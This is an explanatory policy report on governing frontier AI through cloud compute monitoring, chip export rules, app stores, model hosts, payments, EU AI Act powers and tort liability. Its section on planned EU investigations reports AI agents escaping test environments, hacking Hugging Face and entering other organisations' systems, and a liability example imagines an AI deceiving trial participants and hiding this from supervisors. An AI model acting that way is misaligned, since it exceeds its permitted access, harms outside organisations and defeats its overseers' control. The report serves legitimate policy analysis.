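Customers can also hide their identity behind another person or company. Since January 2026 the United States has considered some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The conditions include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes such checks as very hard to carry out inside China, partly because shell companies can conceal who benefits. A cloud provider faces much the same problem when it checks a customer in another country.

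### Content monitoring

Content monitoring means scanning prompts, answers or stored files for signs of misuse. It is the only one of the three methods that directly examines what a customer is trying to do, and it is also the most intrusive, because businesses send medical records, details of unreleased products and legal advice through the same systems. Some providers sell their own AI models, so a customer may be showing its work to a competitor.

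Encryption can make content monitoring impossible. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but the machine decrypts it to compute. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the data unreadable to the provider even during the computation. This prevents a dishonest data centre employee from copying a developer's weights, but it also prevents the provider from inspecting the data for misuse. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job, such as that a developer ran a required test, without revealing the rest. This needs more research, and it helps only with customers who want to prove something.

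The cost comes mostly from false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. Its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. The share of flagged requests that are really part of an attack is

900 ÷ (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%.

If a person spent two minutes on each of the roughly 101,000 flags, the provider would need about 420 reviewers working eight-hour days. It can cut this workload by reviewing only accounts that raise several flags, or by having another AI model do the first review. Both make it easier for careful attackers to spread their activity over many accounts.

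### Usage patterns

A provider can look for suspicious behaviour without reading any content, such as dozens of new accounts that share a payment card, or one customer's machines probing thousands of outside networks. This is relatively cheap because providers already have much of the necessary information for billing and maintenance. Encrypting the content doesn't hide how many chips a customer uses or how much data it sends.

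Usage data can still be sensitive. For instance, they might reveal to a rival when a developer began a large training run. They are also often ambiguous, because a security company testing its clients' networks may look much like a criminal attacking them.

The amount of computing a customer uses is a particularly poor sign of an attack. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, the median cost was $168, an ordinary sum on a cloud bill. Usage patterns are better at revealing large operations, such as an attack on thousands of companies or a secret training run. Heim and colleagues list evasion as an unsolved problem even for training runs, which a customer might disguise or divide among several providers.

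### American law before November 2026

In 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

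The first attempt to make cloud providers identify their customers came in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers renting American servers. Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very capable AI models. Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements in January 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identification rule did not depend on the 2023 order, but it appears to have stalled too.

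The Commerce Department wrote in 2023 that it was concerned about China using rented computing to undermine the chip export controls, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* recounts. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to prevent this by placing some model weights under export control and presuming that certain cloud services would lead to their illegal export. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

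In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal documented one such rental. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, bought 32 server racks containing about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million. The computing was for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. INF Tech did not have to smuggle the chips, because they stayed in Indonesia and only data crossed the border.

Rules on ownership did not prevent this, because Indosat is Indonesian and INF Tech was only its customer. Under those rules, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country, as BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that by August an American agency was examining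 how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, a practice to which the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention.

Congress is considering a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to a chip in the same way as its export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In November, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, said that it or a similar bill would probably advance. The firm's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as upcoming legislation on 4 December, so it had not become law by then.

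### The remote-access rule

BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for Congress. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 before the public could comment, aims to stop companies from getting round the chip controls "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). The fullest account is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule still regulates the movement of chips, not the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, even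 if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. If the data centre's total is simply the sum over its chips, the limit is

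12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips.

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about three times the limit even if each counted as only one H200, and Blackwell chips are faster than H200s.

A patient Chinese developer could train a model close to last year's frontier without exceeding the limit. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 4.5 × 10²³ a week. At full speed, Moonshot could have trained Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 13 weeks, though in practice it might have needed two or three times as long. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time.

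The rule adds together "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a single system, to prevent operators from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper. A customer could still rent from several unconnected operators. Training across them would be difficult, but inference is easy to split because each site can answer different requests.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. This spares large Chinese consumer businesses, but a data centre would have to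 know whether a customer was using the chips for recommendations or to train a language model, and that is hard to see on bare chips.

Data centres that already provide significant compute to the restricted companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

### Finding the ultimate owner

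Under the rule, data centres and chip exporters need to check more than a customer's own address. BIS expects them to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including direct and indirect ownership or control, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Suppose a Dutch software company wants to rent 1,000 H200 chips in Malaysia. The data centre would look up the company's shareholders and find that a holding company in Singapore owns it. It would then have to trace the holding company's ownership up to a parent that no other company controls. If that parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the Dutch company counts as Chinese under the rule. The rule covers compute provided "to or for" a restricted company, so the data centre also has to ask whether the Dutch company will use the chips itself or resell the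 time.

Company registers vary in what they publish, and a front company can name an owner who acts for someone else. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), which discusses a separate American rule on company ownership, warns that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid companies to obtain the ownership data that BIS wants. A data centre that asks a Chinese parent company for the same data could face the same conflict.

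The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. American export law counts being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, even when someone deliberately avoids finding out, which limits the advantage of asking no questions. Proving that a foreign operator had such knowledge is still difficult, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether operators and their suppliers fear the consequences of a mistake.

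Companies already seem to fear the consequences of the rule. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for such projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That count comes from one firm that sells data on the chip industry, and two weeks after the rule is too soon to tell whether Chinese developers lost computing or only had to look for it elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train more at home and use foreign data centres for inference.

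Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules do little to restrict chips that never leave the country, but the Remote Access Security Act could cover remote access to them.

### How far cloud enforcement depends on compute

Cloud enforcement doesn't require a training compute threshold, though a limit like the one in the November rule makes it cheaper. A provider can identify a customer, block an attack in progress or refuse to host a model that failed a government's tests, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

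Governments would find it harder to enforce rules on foreign cloud providers without control over the chip supply. A data centre in Malaysia has reason to obey the US government because it could otherwise lose access to more American-designed chips. If equally good Chinese chips became available, that threat would be much weaker. Governments have more power over providers within their own territory, which they can fine or close regardless of who made the chips. That is enough to protect domestic networks from attackers who rent domestic servers, but a customer can move to another country. Heim and colleagues therefore think many countries need to adopt their scheme.

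Even a provider in the right country has to be willing to act. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so the companies best able to monitor these developers would lose money by cutting them off. They have less reason to protect an unknown customer who rents a few chips, but such a customer is much harder to notice. Small providers may lack the staff to investigate customers. Cloud providers also can't monitor or refuse a criminal who runs an open-weight model on privately owned chips.

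## What can a state enforce through model services, app stores, model hosts and payments?

A state can make a foreign AI service hard to install, reach or pay for by giving orders to firms it has power over, even if the developer has no office or property in that state. This works best on services that depend on those firms every day, and worst on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

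### Orders to firms within reach

A court can rule against a developer in another country, but it can rarely collect a fine unless the developer has money, staff or customers within the court's territory. In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that governments control foreign websites mainly through local intermediaries. Governments can put pressure on these companies because internet providers have local cables, banks hold licences, and Apple and Google earn money in nearly every country.

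The US Congress used this method against TikTok in 2024, when it banned app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025. Although the law had not changed, they restored it in February after the attorney general assured them that they would not be punished.

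In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects companies that host other people's material from liability until they learn that some of it is illegal. They must then act quickly or risk losing that protection. A regulator can therefore put pressure on a host just by telling it about illegal material.

### The developer's own API

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse individual users. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China and other places it does not serve. Microsoft, which sold the same models through its Azure cloud, said its eligible customers in China would keep access. A regional ban therefore fails to block users whom another company selling the model still serves.

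Users can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through another country. Developers have responded by checking who customers are as well as where they connect from. OpenAI asks for a government identity document before an organisation can use some of its advanced models through the API. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China. To apply this rule, it has to trace owners through holding companies, as data centres must under the American chip rules.

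Distillation is harder to stop because each request can look normal. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic looked for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies. Closing the accounts could not recover the answers already collected.

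Developers can also stage a release, giving a model to selected users before the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This left European authorities dependent on an American company for access. In May the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access, while OpenAI was negotiating to offer the European Commission one of its models, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the later Mythos 5 only after months of trying, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

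A government can require developers in its own territory to follow such access rules, but other governments have to bargain. At a July hearing, a European Parliament committee and Anthropic discussed American control over access to frontier models, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Controls that keep a model from Chinese companies could also prevent European defenders from using it.

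### DeepSeek and Grok

In 2025 and early 2026, several countries acted against two chatbots, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. The complaints were about privacy and sexualised images rather than catastrophic risk, but the cases show how much access each measure removed.

| Service and country | Measure | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy | Order to stop processing Italians' data, 30 January 2025 | App missing from Apple's and Google's stores; website still reachable |
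| DeepSeek, South Korea | Suspension of new downloads, 15 February 2025 | Existing users and website unaffected; downloads resumed on 28 April |
| DeepSeek, Germany | Notice to Apple and Google, 27 June 2025 | Decision left to the two companies |
| Grok, Indonesia | Network block, 10 January 2026 | Conditional return on 1 February |
| Grok, Malaysia | Network block, 11 January 2026 | Return on 23 January |
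| Grok, Philippines | Network block, mid-January 2026 | Return later that month |

Italy's data protection authority had asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then issued its order, but people who already had the app could often keep using it.

South Korea won more concessions from DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek accepted a suspension of downloads, stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy before downloads resumed. The suspension gave the regulator leverage because DeepSeek wanted new Korean users. The regulator would have had much less leverage over a developer that did not care about the Korean market.

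Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app or bring its data transfers to China into line with European law. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. This meant she did not have to enforce an order in China, but it left two private companies to decide a disputed question of data protection law.

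None of these measures covered the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone could still download. This hardly matters for privacy, since a copy on a user's own computer sends nothing to China. But if the concern had been R1's ability to help criminals, removing the app would have left most of the risk in place.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok after people used it to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. X, the social network that includes Grok, then announced that the chatbot would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The three governments restored access after receiving assurances about safeguards. But British and Californian authorities had also opened investigations in the same week, so it is unclear how much the blocks contributed to X's decision.

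### How well network blocking works

The simplest way to block a website is through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. The internet provider sets its directory to return no address, or a false one, for the blocked name. Users can get round this by choosing another directory in their settings or by using a VPN. A provider can also block all traffic to the numerical address, which is harder to avoid but may cut off unrelated websites that share it.

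Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for avoiding blocks rose. Programmers are unusually good at finding such tools, so the effect probably lasted longer for the general public, but programmers are the more relevant group for a regulator worried about hacking.

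Studies of piracy show more lasting effects. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined three rounds of court-ordered blocks in Britain. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase use of legal services, because people moved to other pirate sites or used VPNs. When courts blocked 53 sites together in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription sites 7–12% more. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar results.

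The same may hold for AI. If a state blocks one chatbot and leaves ten equally capable ones available, users will move to those. That is acceptable if the others have safeguards, but the block achieves little if they are just as dangerous. Piracy blocks also succeed when they discourage casual users, because each viewer who stops reduces piracy. Discouraging casual users may not be enough when a model can help someone attack a hospital, because one determined user could cause the harm.

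Fast blocking can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Italy's Piracy Shield gives internet providers 30 minutes to block an address that a rights holder reports, and in October 2024 it cut off part of Google Drive. A British court considers evidence before it orders a block. An AI service can share addresses with thousands of other cloud customers, so a quick block could do similar damage. But a court that takes weeks may be too slow to stop an attack.

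### Sites that host model weights

Developers of open-weight models usually publish them on hosting sites, the largest of which is Hugging Face. A state that wants to stop one model could ask the host to remove it. This is more precise than blocking all of Hugging Face, which would also cut off more than a million other models.

Hugging Face has removed models on its own initiative. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse, and published it as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and a copy appeared on the Internet Archive.

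It takes very few people to undo a removal. If 1,000 people have a file and each independently has a 1% chance of publishing it again, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

A host therefore has to act before many people have the file. The largest open models are about one terabyte, which takes 22 hours to download at 100 megabits per second and a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. A host that removed a new model on its first day would probably still be too late. Checking the model before publication would give the host more time, but someone would have to pay for the tests, and the developer could choose another host.

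When one host bans a model, users can move it to another. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) found nearly 35,000 publicly available models for making fake images of real people, mostly on the hosting site Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% depicted women. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

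That is a small share of the original number, so the ban may have made many of these models harder to find, but it does little for people whose faces are in the remaining ones. A host that searches for exact copies will miss fine-tuned versions, just as a cloud provider would. It can also search for names and descriptions, but uploaders soon learn to leave them out.

Removing a hosted model still has some effect. The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, so many users pay another company to run them. A state can order such companies to stop, just as it can with a closed model's API. This would affect ordinary businesses and poorly funded criminals most, while a group with its own hardware could keep running the model.

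### Payments

The best evidence for acting through payment companies comes from *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of spam by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. They followed links in spam emails to the websites, bought some of the medicines, fake luxury goods and software on offer, and recorded which bank received the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

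Sellers could register a new web address in minutes for a few dollars, but opening a new account for card payments took much longer, and few banks were willing to provide one. Closing those accounts would therefore hurt sellers more than closing their websites. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested this by tracking what happened when brand owners complained to the card networks. Persistent complaints led to account closures and seriously disrupted some sellers, while others began screening their customers to keep out investigators.

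Civitai's card processor stopped serving it in May 2025 because the site allowed explicit AI-generated images, even though Civitai had tightened its rules to satisfy payment companies. Pressure over payments thus changed what Civitai hosted, which many complaints had failed to do, but the site stayed online and turned to other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency.

Someone who publishes a model for free needs no payments, unlike a spam seller, who needs one for every sale. In 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue, but the documents stayed online because supporters copied them to hundreds of other sites. Open weights can spread in the same way, though a payment ban can still affect a developer's next model if the developer needs the income to train it.

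Payment controls would be more useful against the hypothetical 12-employee firm that sells access to a model trained for hacking. Its 40 customers pay an average of $50,000 a year each, which would be hard to collect without a bank. The firm could accept cryptocurrency, but some business customers would refuse to use it. To enforce the controls, the bank would also need to know what the firm sells, since "security software" can be defensive or offensive.

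The WikiLeaks case also raised a due process problem, because no court had found the organisation guilty of a crime when the companies cut it off. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local card processor to resume service, so a company under pressure from one country had to restore payments in another. Payment companies can also cause overblocking without naming anything to remove. In July 2025, after payment companies objected to some adult games, the game store itch.io hid all its adult content from search, including legal works that nobody had complained about.

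### The EU's power to take a model off the market

The EU can also give orders to the developer. According to the European Commission, the EU's rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

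A restriction might limit a model to certain customers or versions. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is meant to retrieve what users already have. Withdrawal and recall differ little for a model behind an API, because the developer can close access for everyone in the EU on the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own download page but cannot recall copies users have already downloaded.

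The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This resembles South Korea's bargain with DeepSeek, except that a provider that breaks its commitment faces a formal penalty.

Although the measures in Article 93 are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for ignoring one. The maximum is the same as for refusing a test: €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, which might be more than it earns from some European products. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, tell it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The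 Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Providers facing a restriction or recall also have the procedural rights in the EU's general product law, according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The exception matters for open weights because a dangerous model could easily spread in ten working days.

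The Commission has the least power over a foreign developer that publishes weights for free and has no European business, since such a developer may decide it can ignore the fine. Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission would need another legal basis to act against the sites that carry their models. It could argue that a model supplied in breach of the AI Act is illegal content under the Digital Services Act, much as Berlin's commissioner argued about the DeepSeek app. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument for a file of weights.

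### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic stems from incidents in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google later disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the test. The formal investigations that Bloomberg expects would cover only OpenAI and Anthropic.

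The Commission's requests for information cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin, the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc says the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU, which could help it show that European law applies.

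Whether the AI Act applies to an agent that escapes during development is disputed. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considered it a stretch to say that a company had put such an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays both statements, notes that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

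The comparison is a good argument for regulating such tests, but it doesn't show that the Act regulates them. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service.

The first exemption is probably too narrow to cover a company that mainly builds products. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the evaluator Apollo Research, compares the exemption with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. By analogy, a small model trained only to study how AI fails might be exempt, while a model built to improve a company's commercial AI would not be. The comparison helps, but a court does not have to follow it, because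 the AI Act defines neither kind of research.

Article 2(8) is the stronger defence. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test which reaches a real company's network is not exempt. The companies could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and that nobody planned for these tests to reach a real network. On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better argument about the tests themselves.

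The Commission has a stronger case if a company was already using the model for its own work. Pistillo argues that such internal deployment can count as putting an AI system into service, which would end the testing exemption. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises the same issue for the Hugging Face attack, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report. But the Act's definition of putting into service refers to a provider's "own use in the Union", and a model that staff use only in San Francisco may not qualify.

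The Commission could also act through models already on the European market. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including its development. If the Commission can connect an escape to one of these models, it can ask whether the provider's assessment was good enough without claiming authority over every experiment. This would not cover a model that the company never releases or builds into a product.

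The same gap could also leave some incidents unreported to regulators. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The Commission also cannot threaten to withdraw a model that has never been on the market, so it would have to rely on fines and on the company's wish to keep selling its other models in Europe.

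## When does liability make an AI developer more careful?

Liability makes a developer more careful if the developer expects to pay for most of the harm it causes. This works best for accidents that victims can trace to the developer and that the developer can afford to compensate. It works badly for catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this problem, but it depends on awards far larger than American courts normally allow.

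For liability to work, victims must be able to identify a defendant with the money to pay damages, but the court doesn't need to know how much compute the developer used.

### Negligence and strict liability

A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone. The victim can sue for damages, a payment that normally equals the harm. Without the threat of a lawsuit, a developer keeps the profit from a model while third parties bear much of the risk. Weil (2024) calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

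Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it took too little care. The best-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether the owner of a barge should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Care was due if

B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the cost of a precaution (B) should be compared with how much it reduces the expected harm (P × L). Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, for example by helping terrorists build a bioweapon. The expected harm is $1 billion. Better safeguards would cost $300 million and halve the risk. Because they would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, which is more than they cost, a developer that leaves them out is negligent.

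Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. It therefore bears the same total cost as society, the safeguards plus the expected harm, so it too has reason to buy the safeguards. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that both strict liability and negligence produce the right level of care if courts make no mistakes and defendants can pay.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow. Even with the safeguards, the model's expected harm is $500 million. Suppose that releasing it is worth $400 million to the developer, after the cost of the safeguards, and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing and releases the model, although society loses $100 million on average. Under strict liability, it would hold the model back. Courts can't easily correct this within negligence because,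 according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current American law does not count declining to build or release a model as a reasonable precaution.

| If the developer can pay in full | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Right level, if the court sets the standard correctly | Right level |
| Risky activity | Too much, because a careful developer pays nothing | Right amount, if the developer also receives the benefits |
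| What the court must establish | The harm, its cause, what the developer did and what it should have done | The harm and its cause |

The main economic argument against strict liability is that developers rarely receive all the benefits of their models. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) raises the concern that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil replies that governments can subsidise useful research directly while still holding developers liable for harm.

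Strict liability has a clearer advantage in leaving a court less to establish. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI's complexity obscures the facts of any negligence, so victims may be unable to prove it. A victim would have to use records that the developer holds to identify a reasonable step, perhaps a different training method, that would have prevented the injury. A negligence standard also can't include precautions that a court can't observe, such as how attentively engineers read test results.

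Published standards help courts decide whether a developer took reasonable care. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts consider what practice is reasonable as well as what is common. Voluntary guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can therefore carry legal weight even if most developers ignore it. But a developer that meets the standard has little reason to look for safer methods. Weil argues that only strict liability rewards developers for inventing them, because under it they pay less whenever they cause less harm.

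Liability may also discourage developers from investigating risks, since an internal report about a risk helps a victim prove that the developer knew of it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, and points out that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover these risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or neutral experts to have the power to investigate before harm occurs. Strict liability reduces the problem because the victim doesn't have to prove what the developer knew, but some of the problem remains if knowing about the risk can lead to punitive damages.

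### A developer that cannot pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

The same applies to large companies when the possible harm is large enough. Suppose that the developer in the example is worth $100 billion. If the catastrophe happens, it loses $100 billion, not $1 trillion, so its expected liability is

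0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million,

a tenth of the expected harm. The safeguards halve this and save the firm $50 million. They cost $300 million, so the firm declines them, although they would save society $500 million.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because taking due care eliminates a defendant's liability instead of only reducing it. The safeguards would then save the firm $100 million, which is still less than they cost. They would save more than they cost only if the firm were worth more than $300 billion under negligence, or more than $600 billion under strict liability.

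Even $100 billion is a generous estimate of what victims could collect, because a company's market value depends largely on future profits, which a catastrophe might destroy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and the expertise of staff, who can leave. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, while many start-ups plausibly could not. The start-ups' finances have changed since, but $20 billion is only a fiftieth of the harm in the example.

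The imaginary firm with 12 employees, which sells a model trained to exploit software, has far less to lose. If it is worth $10 million and an attack with its model costs hospitals $500 million, it has no financial reason to care about 98% of the harm. It could be sued even if its model fell below a compute threshold, but the threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter it.

Shavell's survey lists several remedies. A court can hold another party liable if it has money and some control over the party that caused the harm, as when a contractor pays for a subcontractor's accident. The threat of prison can deter managers who have little money at stake. A state can require a minimum level of assets, make insurance compulsory, or tax the expected harm in advance. The $100 billion firm could easily pay a tax of $1 billion, and it would buy the safeguards if they cut the tax to $500 million. The tax works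 without an accident or a trial, but someone has to estimate the risk before release. Weil thinks this would be much harder than taxing carbon emissions, because it is far less clear how much danger a particular decision by an AI developer adds than how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for a possible catastrophe in advance, when they cause smaller accidents whose damages they can afford. If an accident suggests that the same model could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation the developer owes.

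Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The court would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages, so that the total equals the expected harm.

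This fits a well-established argument for punitive damages. Shavell considers them harmful in general, because they can make defendants too cautious, but thinks they are justified when defendants sometimes escape liability. If courts hold only one polluter in four liable, each of those polluters should pay four times the harm it caused. A developer that goes bankrupt in a catastrophe similarly escapes most of its liability.

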